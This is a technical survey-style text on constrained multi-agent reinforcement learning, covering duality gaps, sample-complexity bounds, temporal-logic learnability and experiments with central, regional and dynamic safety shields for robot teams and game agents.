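A learner without a model has to try actions to find out what they do, so theorists measure its work largely in samples, or observed transitions. For a single agent, theorists know almost exactly how many more samples a limit on expected cost requires. Teams are harder, partly because they have many joint states and joint actions, and partly because agents who choose independently cannot carry out every joint policy. Temporal-logic goals pose a separate difficulty, which appears even with one agent and three states.

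### A constrained MDP as a linear program

Suppose that a run stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, so that with γ = 0.9 it lasts ten steps on average. Let ν(s,a) be the probability that the agent's last move before the run stops is action a in state s. These probabilities make up the policy's occupation measure:

ν(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The return of the policy is then J(π) = Σ r(s,a) ν(s,a) / (1 − γ), and the expected cost J_c(π) has the same form with c in place of r. Both are linear in ν. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this to search over occupation measures instead of policies. For one agent and one cost limit d, the problem is:

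maximise Σ r(s,a) ν(s,a) / (1 − γ)

subject to Σ c(s,a) ν(s,a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d,

Σₐ ν(s′,a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ ν(s,a) P(s′|s,a) for every state s′,

ν(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

Here ρ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′. The middle condition requires that the agent be in s′ only if it started there or moved there. The policy chooses action a in state s with probability ν(s,a) divided by the sum of ν over all actions in s. Every condition is linear, so a standard solver needs only polynomial time in the number of state-action pairs. But that number grows quickly with the size of the team. The program has 500 unknowns for one warehouse robot and 62.5 billion for four.

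The same linearity explains why replacing the constraint with a penalty on cost works for one agent. The average of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy, so the set of achievable measures is convex. If each policy is plotted as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis, the points therefore fill a convex shape. A penalty λ corresponds to a line of slope λ resting on top of this shape, and the height of the line at cost d is the bound that the penalty gives. Because the shape is convex, some line touches it exactly at d. The lowest bound therefore equals the best achievable return, and the duality gap is zero.

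For example, suppose a robot can take a short cut that earns 10 points with 0.2 expected collisions, or a detour that earns 8 points with none, and the limit is 0.1 expected collisions. Taking each route half of the time meets the limit and earns 9 points on average. With a penalty of 10 points per collision, both routes score 8 points. Adding back 1 point for the 0.1 permitted collisions gives a bound that is also 9.

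### Samples for a single agent

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) work out how many samples a constraint adds when the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state. Their algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the counts, and runs a primal-dual method on the estimated model. The agent then randomly picks one of the policies the method produced over its rounds and follows it.

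In these bounds, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with a discount factor γ their totals are at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. The accuracy ε is the most by which the learned policy's return may fall short of the best return. The Slater constant ζ is the slack in the constraint, which is the cost limit d minus the lowest expected cost any policy achieves.

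Without a constraint, learning takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. Vaswani and colleagues prove that the same number is enough with a constraint if the learned policy may exceed the limit by ε. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, learning takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. The ratio of the two bounds is 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². With γ = 0.9, strict compliance therefore requires about 100 times as many samples when ζ = 1 and about 10,000 times as many when ζ = 0.1.

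The extra factor comes from a safety margin. The learner can only estimate its costs, so it must use a lower limit, d − Δ, where Δ covers the estimation error. Following the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of its runs lowers the expected cost by Δ. The return of a run is at most 1/(1 − γ), so this lowers the expected return by at most Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)). To keep that loss below ε, Δ must be about ε(1 − γ)ζ, and substituting this value for ε in the first bound gives the second. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, the learner must estimate its costs ten times as precisely, which takes a hundred times as many samples.

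"No violation" means only that, with high probability, the learned policy's expected cost is within the limit, so individual runs can still have collisions. A limit of zero would rule those out, but it leaves no slack, so the bound does not apply.

If one controller commands a whole team, S and A are the numbers of joint states and joint actions. The table gives both bounds for the ten-by-ten warehouse floor with γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and ζ = 1. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

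| Robots | Samples if small violations are acceptable | Samples if no violation is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ |

Strict compliance multiplies the number of samples by 100 whatever the size of the team, while each additional robot multiplies it by 500. The exponential growth therefore comes from the joint states and actions, and would occur without any constraint. Constraints can add to it indirectly if crowding uses up the slack, because even the most careful policy may have more collisions when there are more robots on the floor. The bounds describe the hardest problems of a given size. A learner that can apply what it learns in one aisle to all the others may need far fewer samples, but these theorems don't cover that case.

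Most robots cannot start from an arbitrary state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that must act step by step, in episodes of H steps. It needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes if it may exceed the limit by ε, and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed it at all. H corresponds to 1/(1 − γ), so for H = 10 and ζ = 1 the strict requirement again multiplies the number of episodes by 100. The strict guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. During learning, the algorithm encourages exploration by assuming that rarely tried moves use less of the limit than the data suggest, and some of its policies may exceed the limit.

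For tasks without an end, such as patrolling, the natural measure is the average reward per step. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find the same pattern for this measure. If small violations are allowed, the constraint requires no extra samples. Strict compliance multiplies the number of samples by 1/ζ², a factor they prove unavoidable. Here ζ is the slack in an average between 0 and 1, so a slack of 0.1 again means 100 times as many samples.

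Teams often have many constraints, such as a separate collision limit for every pair of robots. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs m times as many samples when there are m constraints if small violations are acceptable, and m³ times as many if they are not. Ten robots have 45 pairs, so m³ is about 91,000. This factor grows only polynomially with the number of robots, and it may be avoidable. The paper cites an earlier algorithm whose bound for the case with no violations grows only linearly with m, although it contains the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the fifth.

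### Agents that randomise independently

The linear program for a team gives a probability to every joint action, so its solution may require the robots to coordinate their random choices. In many systems each robot instead draws its own action from its own policy. The team then follows a product policy, in which the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities:

π(a|s) = π₁(a₁|s) × … × πₙ(aₙ|s)

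Chen, Huang and Zhou show what this adds to the linear program. For two agents, every state s and every pair of actions must satisfy

ν(s,a₁,a₂) · ν(s) = ν₁(s,a₁) · ν₂(s,a₂),

where ν(s) is the sum of ν over all joint actions in s, and ν₁ and ν₂ are sums over the other agent's actions. This condition multiplies unknowns by each other, so the problem is no longer linear. The set of solutions is no longer convex either, because the average of two product policies is usually not a product policy. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for optimisation problems of this general kind.

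The difficulty arises only when constraints are combined with independent agents. A single agent's constrained problem can be solved as a linear program. A team without constraints always has an optimal deterministic policy, which is automatically a product policy. Combining the two causes difficulty because constraints make randomness useful, and independent agents can produce only some kinds of randomness.

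In a small example of the effect, two robots stand at a heavy crate, and each can lift (1) or wait (0). If both lift, the team earns 1 point. If both wait, it earns nothing, and if only one lifts, the crate tips and the team loses 1 point. The lift blocks an aisle, so the robots may lift together at most half the time. Apart from 3 points subtracted from every reward, this is the counterexample in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023).

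If the robots share a coin, they can both lift on heads and both wait on tails. They meet the limit exactly and earn 0.5 points on average. Now suppose that they choose independently, lifting with probabilities p and q. Their average reward is

pq − p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = 3pq − p − q,

and the limit requires pq ≤ 0.5. For any given value of pq, the sum p + q is smallest when p = q, so the best choice is p = q = √0.5, or about 0.707. The reward is then 1.5 − 1.414, or about 0.086. Both robots lift half of the time, as the limit allows, but in 41 per cent of attempts one lifts alone.

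With a penalty λ on lifting together, the robots maximise 3pq − p − q − λ(pq − 0.5). For any λ, they can reach the maximum without randomising. They get 1 − λ/2 if both lift and λ/2 if both wait, and a mismatch is never better than both waiting. The upper bound is lowest when lifting and waiting give the same value, which happens at λ = 1, where the bound is 0.5. Independent robots can get at most 0.086 within the limit, so the duality gap is about 0.414. If return is plotted against the probability of lifting together, the bound lies on the straight line between "both wait" and "both lift", and the best independent policies lie on a curve below it.

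At λ = 1, "both wait" and "both lift" score equally well, so the robots have no reason to prefer the safe one. Alatur and colleagues point out that solving the penalized problem can therefore return a policy that breaks the limit. A primal-dual method would switch between the two as the penalty λ rises and falls. If the robots then draw one of the past policies together, the draw acts as the shared coin and they earn 0.5. If each robot instead copies only its own average behaviour and lifts half of the time, the reward is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, which is worse than never lifting.

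Chen, Huang and Zhou examined primal-dual methods, which were already the main approach to constrained teams. They show that the duality gap is positive exactly when every best joint policy needs coordinated randomness. In that case, their bound on constraint violation contains a term proportional to the gap, which doesn't shrink with more training, and they construct an example in which the method never produces a policy that satisfies the constraints. They also propose an algorithm without Lagrange multipliers. When the team is badly violating a constraint, the algorithm reduces that violation, and otherwise it improves the reward. This avoids the duality gap but introduces another error, which disappears only if the effect of a joint action is the sum of the effects of the individual actions. Each of the two algorithms finds the best policy in some examples where the other fails.

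The crate game has only one state and four joint actions, so the gap has little to do with problem size. It can also be easy to remove. A random seed that the robots agree on in advance gives them a shared coin, and even a shared clock would let them lift on even steps and wait on odd ones. But a planner that uses such signals freely has to consider every joint action. For ten robots with five moves each, independent policies need 50 probabilities per joint state, while a general joint policy needs 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Optimizing independent policies is a non-convex problem, while optimizing a general joint policy is a linear program whose size grows exponentially with the number of robots.

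### The curse of multiagency

Researchers call this growth of the joint action space, and the growth in samples that follows from it, the curse of multiagency. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain it for games in which every agent has its own reward. The obvious method samples every joint action in every state, estimates the game and solves the estimate. If agent i has Aᵢ actions and an episode lasts H steps, this takes on the order of

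S · H⁴ · (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) / ε²

samples. A method called Q-FTRL replaces the product by a sum and needs only

S · H⁴ · (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / ε².

For ten robots with five moves each, the factor falls from 9.8 million to 50. No method can reduce it below the order of the largest Aᵢ, which is 5 here.

Q-FTRL achieves this because each agent keeps estimates only for its own actions. To decide whether to go north, a robot needs only an estimate of how well going north works on average, given how the others currently behave, and not a separate estimate for each of the 5⁹ combinations of moves the others could make. These averages change as the others change their behaviour, so the algorithm has to keep choosing new samples to match. A learner with a single agent can sample everything equally often.

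The saving depends on which kind of equilibrium the agents must learn. The sum bound holds for coarse correlated equilibria, in which the agents may use a shared random signal and none can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it and follow its own policy. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently and none can gain by changing only its own policy. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, report that learning a Nash equilibrium in a general game can take exponentially many samples. However, Q-FTRL finds Nash equilibria in games between two agents with opposite interests, and other algorithms avoid exponential growth in potential games, where a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its policy.

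An equilibrium can be a poor result for a team with a common goal. In the crate game without the limit, "both always wait" is an equilibrium because a robot that lifts alone loses a point. Always waiting earns nothing, while lifting together would earn 1 point every time. The bounds for Q-FTRL also cover only rewards and include no limit on any cost.

Alatur and colleagues include such limits for potential games. Their algorithm starts from a policy known to be safe and lets one agent at a time search for its best policy within the limits while the others keep theirs fixed. Each search is a constrained problem for a single agent, so it has no duality gap and involves only that agent's actions. The agent that would gain most then changes its policy, and the process repeats until no agent can gain much. Leaving out the numbers of states and actions, this takes on the order of H⁸/(ε³ζ²) samples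 with a simulator. If exploration itself has to be safe, the order is H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²), where c is at most ζ. However, the team may stop at a poor equilibrium. If the two robots at the crate start by always waiting, neither can improve alone, so the algorithm leaves them there with a reward of 0.

In all these bounds, S is still the number of joint states. Ten robots on the warehouse floor have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, so reducing the action count from 9.8 million to 50 still leaves 5 × 10²¹ state-action pairs. To avoid this growth too, a method has to assume something about how the agents affect one another.

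Gai and Shi assume that each agent's rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features of the state and of its own action, whatever policies the others follow. Their algorithm then needs on the order of H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples, regardless of the number of states, to find a coarse correlated equilibrium that still holds if the environment differs somewhat from the simulator. With 50 features, H = 10 and ε = 1, this is about 10¹⁴ samples. The bound may be far from tight, but it shows that a method can avoid exponential growth and still be impractical.

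Another approach approximates the team by an infinite population. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, consider N identical agents that affect one another only through the shares of agents in each state and taking each action. They model one typical agent in an infinite population, which reduces the task to a single-agent problem. They solve this problem with a slightly stricter limit so that the real team stays within its own. For a large enough team, the loss in reward is then at most on the order of (√X + √U)/√N, where X and U are the numbers of states and actions of one agent. Halving this bound takes four times as many agents. With 100 states and five actions, the expression equals about 1.2 for 100 agents and 0.12 for 10,000.

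The crowd model suits limits on total energy use or congestion. It handles collisions poorly, because a collision depends on where two particular robots are, and two robots barely change the shares in a large population. The limit also applies to the average cost over the population, so a few agents could incur most of the cost.

### Temporal-logic goals and finite samples

The bounds above are all "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, meaning that after a stated number of samples the learned policy is, with high probability, nearly optimal. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for most LTL goals, no algorithm can give such a guarantee if the transition probabilities are completely unknown.

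A three-state example shows the idea behind the proof. A robot stands in front of a jammed gate with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the gate with probability p, and each press of the other locks it permanently with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The goal is F open, "eventually the gate is open". Repeatedly pressing the opening button achieves this with probability 1, while repeatedly pressing the other achieves it with probability 0. Until the gate opens or locks, the robot has no evidence about which button is which, and the chance of either event happening within N presses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, the robot has about a 1 per cent chance of identifying the buttons within 10,000 presses, and otherwise it has to guess.

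To be right with probability 1 − δ, the robot needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) presses. For δ = 0.1 this is 16 presses if p = 0.1 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, it can never be sure that it has pressed enough times. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on problems of this type, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

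The same problem affects safety rules, such as the goal G ¬locked, "the gate is never locked". *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reached the same negative result for safety and reachability goals at about the same time. A shield avoids the problem because its model already lists every possible transition, however rare, whereas a learner has to wait for a transition to happen.

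Yang and colleagues prove that the only formulas that avoid this problem are finitary ones, which a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide. Examples are "no collision in the next 100 steps" and "at the dock within 50 steps". For any other formula, there is either a repeating pattern of events that satisfies it if continued for ever but can be followed at any time by events that violate it, or a pattern that violates it if continued for ever but can be followed at any time by events that satisfy it. The proof makes the transition to those later events rare, as in the example with the gate, so no finite number of samples is certain to reveal it.

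A time limit therefore restores the guarantee. The learner adds progress on the formula to the state, gives a reward for success at the end, and uses an ordinary algorithm with a PAC bound. The guarantee does not cover what happens after the limit. A policy that avoids collisions for 100 steps may enter the dead-end aisle at step 99 with the cart close behind. Some goals also have no useful finite version. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the finite variants of LTL used by many methods cannot express properties of infinite sequences, such as "visit every aisle again and again for ever".

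Discounting has a similar effect because it makes the distant future unimportant. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps contributes at most 0.5 per cent of the largest possible total. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises this by showing that PAC learning is possible whenever an algorithm can compute, for any desired accuracy, how many initial steps of a run determine its value to that accuracy. Suppose the robot at the gate earns γᵏ if the gate opens at press k. If p is one in a million, the right button is worth about 0.000009 and the wrong one 0. Either button then counts as nearly optimal, so the guarantee holds but is little evidence that the gate will open. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that no translation of safety or reachability goals into discounted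 rewards preserves near-optimality in every unknown MDP.

Several temporal-logic methods, including one by Hahn and colleagues that provably finds the best policy, have a parameter that brings the discounted goal closer to the original formula. These methods are consistent with the impossibility result because, as Yang and colleagues explain, the learned policy becomes optimal as the parameter approaches its limit, but nobody can tell how close it must get without knowing the transition probabilities.

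Other methods keep the formula but need more information or give weaker guarantees. PAC learning becomes possible if the learner is given the smallest transition probability in the model, or the time the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. An algorithm can also report how far from optimal its policy might be when its time runs out, but in bad cases it can only report that the gap is somewhere between 0 and 1.

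Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, drop the requirement to learn a good policy by a known deadline. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ. If the assumption holds, the policy it learns is within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The assumption is wrong at first but eventually becomes true. If the smallest probability is one in a million, this happens in stage 20. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage onwards every policy is exactly optimal. The result extends from reachability to all LTL goals, because the hard part of learning an LTL goal is reaching a set of states from which the agent can satisfy the formula with certainty. However, the stage at which the policies become optimal depends on the unknown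 probabilities, so a user cannot tell when to stop.

Apart from increasing the number of states, adding agents slows these methods by making some joint transitions rarer. If each of five robots independently slips with probability 0.1 at every step, all five slip at once with probability 0.00001. The smallest transition probability in a joint model can therefore shrink exponentially with the number of robots, and a learner that has to see the rarest joint events then needs exponentially more samples. If the robots are known to slip independently, the learner can avoid this by estimating each robot's chance of slipping separately, but the independence assumption fails when, for example, one patch of oil makes several robots slip together.

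## Experiments with one central shield and with shields divided by region

In theory, each additional agent multiplies the work of computing a shield. Experiments with one central shield for a whole team have reached their limit at sizes far below billions of states. The largest models in this literature come from problems in which only one agent learns and the shield is computed using assumed behaviour for the others.

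### One learner among moving opponents

Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields within two seconds for small problems. In a grid of fifteen by nine cells, a second robot circled the centre, and the shield had to keep the learner from hitting it or a wall. The two robots had at most 135² = 18,225 joint positions, and computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. The shield for a nine-by-nine grid took 2 seconds, probably because it also had to stop the robot from staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The safety game for the water tank had 602 states. In the Atari game Seaquest, the learner steered a submarine using images of the screen, while the shield tracked only depth, oxygen and the number of divers picked up. In every case, the shield's guarantee was absolute within the abstraction.

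In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) tackled a much larger problem, the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by up to four ghosts. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because it records which dots are left. The safety model leaves out the dots, which affect only the score, and keeps the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is, which still gives about 10¹² states. The ghosts move according to fixed probabilities, which the researchers estimated by observing the ghosts in smaller mazes.

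The program computes the risk for each position separately, using only the states reachable within ten steps, so it never builds the whole model. It can ignore any ghost too far away to reach Pac-Man in that time. It also treats the ghosts one at a time and then combines the risks as if getting caught by one ghost were independent of getting caught by another. In a maze with 250 open cells, Pac-Man and four ghosts have about 10¹² joint positions, but Pac-Man and one ghost have only 62,500, so four separate calculations cover 250,000 in total.

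| Ghosts | Maze | Separate risk calculations | Computing time | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 7 | 5,912 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | 17 × 6 | 5,841 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | 17 × 10 | 51,732 | 61 minutes | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | 27 × 25 | 269,426 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

The win rates are for 300 games of training. The average calculation took between 0.07 and 0.18 seconds and didn't get slower with more ghosts, so most of the increase in total time comes from the larger mazes.

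In return, the shield gives a weaker guarantee. It allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk available, so with δ = 0.5 Pac-Man may take up to twice the lowest risk. If every move is dangerous, the shield still allows the least dangerous one. The risks cover only ten steps and, as usual for probabilistic shields, assume safe play after the current move. Jansen and colleagues report that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately can hide the same danger. If ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor, Pac-Man is trapped. But he could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so the separate risks are both zero, and so is the combined figure.

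Another of the paper's experiments shielded only part of the map. In a simulated warehouse, one learning forklift shares the corridors with others, and all must pass through a crowded area near the exit. Without a shield, 16 per cent of training runs succeeded. A shield for the eight crossings nearest the exit raised this to 71 per cent, and shielding more crossings had little further effect. Partial shielding saves computation when the danger is concentrated, but it leaves the forklift unprotected outside the shielded area.

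*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that shielding can handle billions of states, citing the 2020 version of this work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020). That figure is, if anything, low for the Pac-Man maze, but it describes the whole problem the shield covers, and each calculation involved only about a million states. The method reached billions of states by limiting the horizon and treating the opponents separately, and it had only one agent to control. A central shield that keeps a team safe forever has to judge joint actions over the whole winning region, so the Pac-Man result doesn't show that anyone could compute one for four warehouse robots.

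Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall have since sped up the calculation for single agents. Their *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces linear programming, which scales poorly, with a form of value iteration, which refines its estimate of each state's risk in repeated passes. The shield keeps a strict probabilistic guarantee throughout training and afterwards. A faster calculation would also help a central shield, but it would not reduce the number of joint states.

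### Computing the shield during the run

A shield computed in advance covers many situations that never occur. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead compute the shield while the agent is running, and only for states the agent is about to reach. They test this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake moves through corridors and chooses a direction at each crossing. When the learner's snake enters a corridor, the program starts calculating the risk of each exit from the next crossing, accounting for every move the other snake might make in the meantime. The calculation finishes before the snake arrives, so the shield can block exits that are too risky.

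The time this takes depends mainly on the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the program looks. In 200 measurements for each setting, every calculation with a horizon of up to 17 steps finished within a second. With 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. With horizons close to 30, the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest took minutes. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that computing a shield in advance for such a horizon would take days, because the map has thousands of situations in which the snake must decide.

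Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 cells made little difference, although it greatly increases the number of possible configurations. Adding snakes would matter much more. In the worst case, the number of states is on the order of

h · l^(nₐ) · l^(nₑ),

where h is the horizon, l is the length of the snakes, and nₐ and nₑ are the numbers of crossings that the learner and its opponent can reach within the horizon. Each further snake adds another factor of the same form. With snakes of length 10 and three crossings within reach, one more opponent could multiply the number of states by 1,000. Online shielding therefore makes large maps manageable, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of agents nearby. The experiments had two.

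With a horizon of 15 steps, the learner never lost a game to a collision during training. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield on, while a learner that trained and played without a shield won 54. However, the guarantee covers only the steps within the horizon, and the calculation time cannot be predicted. If the snake reaches a crossing before the shield is ready, it needs a safe way to wait. The method therefore suits a service robot in a long corridor better than a car in traffic, because the robot has more time before its next decision.

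The computation also has to continue for as long as the system is in use. In a harder version of the game, Könighofer and colleagues trained several learners and then had each play 1,000 games with the shield off. The learner trained without a shield won 870 games, while one trained behind a standard shield won 698. Penalising the learner for every action the shield blocked raised this to 776 at best. With the shield on, all the learners won between 906 and 925 games.

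### One shield for a whole team

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested a central shield with several learners on four grid maps, each with two agents that had to reach their own targets without colliding. The shield replaced each unsafe joint action with a safe one that changed as few agents' moves as possible, and the agents whose moves it changed received a penalty. They computed the shields with Slugs, a general program for solving the games from which shields are derived. Each map took less than two minutes on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

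After 1,000 training episodes, agents that had learned without a shield still collided on every map, averaging between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in the evaluation. Agents with the central shield had no collisions. Raising the penalty for collisions was no substitute for the shield. On two of the maps, agents trained with a simple learning algorithm and large penalties stopped pursuing their targets altogether.

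The researchers then tried to compute central shields for more than two agents on these maps and failed. The theory makes this plausible. If a shield for two robots on the warehouse floor took two minutes and the time grew in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, a shield for three would take 17 hours and one for four almost a year.

Still, a program written for this one kind of problem could probably handle three warehouse robots and perhaps four, because the table of allowed joint actions for three fits easily in memory. The maps also don't need much planning ahead. Every agent can stay where it is at any time, so from any position without a collision, the agents can remain safe indefinitely by stopping. A program could therefore wait until the agents propose a joint action and then check whether any two of them would collide. The number of pairs to check grows only with the square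 of the number of agents. Choosing the smallest correction may take longer, but the program can always tell every agent to stay. Solving a safety game in advance is worth the effort when stopping can be dangerous, for example because a vehicle needs room to brake or a cart outside the team's control is approaching.

Three agents were also a problem in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021). In its task, agents collect six flags in a building and try to avoid cameras. The model has about 15,000 states with one agent and 820 million with three. These sizes are consistent with a factor of 2⁶ = 64 for the flags and about 234 for each agent. The paper groups the states into a smaller model instead of computing a shield for the full one directly. An action in the smaller model is a sequence of steps, such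 as walking to another room. The researchers generated 1,000 joint policies for this model and checked each one against limits on the probability of getting caught and targets for performance. Only one policy passed. A shield held the agents to this policy during training, and the final agents met all the limits. For example, the second agent was caught in 12 per cent of runs, against a limit of 30 per cent. The method keeps a probabilistic guarantee but gives up most of the permissiveness, because it blocks even safe behaviour that departs from the chosen policy.

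### A shield for each block of the map

Robots at opposite ends of a warehouse can't collide in the next few steps, so a shield doesn't need to check their actions together. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore replace the central shield with "factored shields". They divide the map into blocks and compute a shield for each one to monitor the agents inside it.

Moving agents between blocks is the difficult part. At every step, a program assigns each agent to the shield of its current block. If an agent's next move would cross a border, the program turns the move into two requests, one to leave the old block and one to join the new one. Each shield checks the moves and requests in its own block and replaces unsafe ones with "stay". The agent crosses if both shields allow it and otherwise stays where it is.

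Each regional shield has to allow for a refusal by its neighbour. Suppose robot 1 is in the last cell of a block and requests to cross into the next block, while robot 2 tries to move into robot 1's cell. The first block's shield must hold robot 2 back for a step, because the next block's shield may still refuse robot 1. A central shield could let both robots move at once. With regional shields, a line of robots has to open a gap at every border, and with 3 × 3 blocks there is a border every three cells.

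These delays appear in the results for the four maps, where ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield with two agents. The table gives the average number of steps to reach the targets.

| Map | Best possible | No shield | Central shield | Shields for 3 × 3 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
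| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

With block shields, the agents took 4 to 17 per cent more steps than with a central shield. On the MIT map, the average reward also fell from 74 to 38. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions.

The researchers tested four agents on two navigation tasks in open space, Cross and Antipodal. They rounded positions to multiples of 0.1 and used blocks of 5 × 5 such positions. Over 20,000 training episodes, agents without a shield collided about 207 times in Cross and 14,419 times in Antipodal, or roughly 1 and 72 times per 100 episodes. With block shields, they never collided. Rewards were similar in Cross, but agents without a shield earned more in Antipodal. Computing the shields again took less than two minutes.

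This is strong evidence that block shields can protect a team for which the researchers could not compute a central shield. The guarantee is still absolute, but it relies on agents being able to stop safely whenever a shield rejects a request. The rule must also be local, such as a ban on collisions, because a limit on how many robots may charge at once across the whole building cannot be split into blocks. Each shield must receive the position of every agent in its block and exchange answers with neighbouring shields at every step. The researchers designed the blocks by hand.

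The saving depends on the agents staying spread out. In a 3 × 3 block, each agent can be in one of nine cells or outside, and it can make one of five moves or ask to join or leave. A shield that handles k agents therefore has up to (10 × 7)ᵏ = 70ᵏ state-action pairs, which is 4,900 for two agents, 24 million for four and 118 billion for six. Six agents in nine cells require more state-action pairs than four robots on the entire ten-by-ten floor. The total work grows only with the number of blocks if the number of agents per block has a fixed limit, and identical blocks can share one shield. But the growth is again exponential in the number of agents if the whole team may gather in one block.

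Engineers can impose a limit by barring new agents from a full block. This keeps the computation small but prevents safe behaviour in the places many agents need to reach, such as a loading dock or the exit of the simulated warehouse.

### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders cause delays even when a robot is alone near one. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding*, a two-page paper by Xiao, Lyu and Dolan from 2023, removes the borders and lets the shields follow the agents. At each step, its program groups agents that are close together. When two groups meet, their shields merge into one that monitors all the agents in both groups, and when the agents move apart, the shield splits again. Because the groups keep changing, the program has to compute new shields during the run. To do this fast enough, it solves a game that lasts only k steps.

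In tests on four maps with four agents each, both dynamic shields and block shields prevented all collisions. The agents with dynamic shields earned more reward and needed fewer steps than those with block shields, and eventually they were about as quick as agents without a shield. They learned with the same algorithm that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had been able to use with only two agents.

The limited look-ahead raises doubt about Xiao and colleagues' statement that every action is safe at every time step, because winning a k-step game only means that the agents can avoid a collision for k steps. In the dead-end aisle from the theory of safety games, suppose the robot is two cells deep, the cart is two steps from the cell just outside the mouth, and the shield looks two turns ahead. The shield allows this state because the cart can't hit the robot within two turns if the robot stays where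 it is. But the robot can no longer get out before the cart arrives. Recomputing the shield at every step doesn't help, because there may be no safe move left by the time the collision is within two turns. The backward pass needed six rounds to find all the losing states in this example, so the shield would have needed a much longer look-ahead.

The objection is therefore correct in general, but it probably does not affect these experiments. The agents could stay in place at every step, and the obstacles were part of the map. As long as agents that might collide on the next move always share a shield, they can avoid every later collision by stopping, so the guarantee holds permanently even if k is 1. For vehicles that cannot stop at once, the shield needs an additional condition. Könighofer and colleagues describe one solution, model predictive shielding, which accepts an action only if a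 known safe policy could still bring the system within k steps to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. This restores the permanent guarantee, but it requires such a policy and blocks any action after which that policy would need more than k steps. Shields for vehicles with momentum would also have to merge earlier, to leave room for braking, so the groups would be larger.

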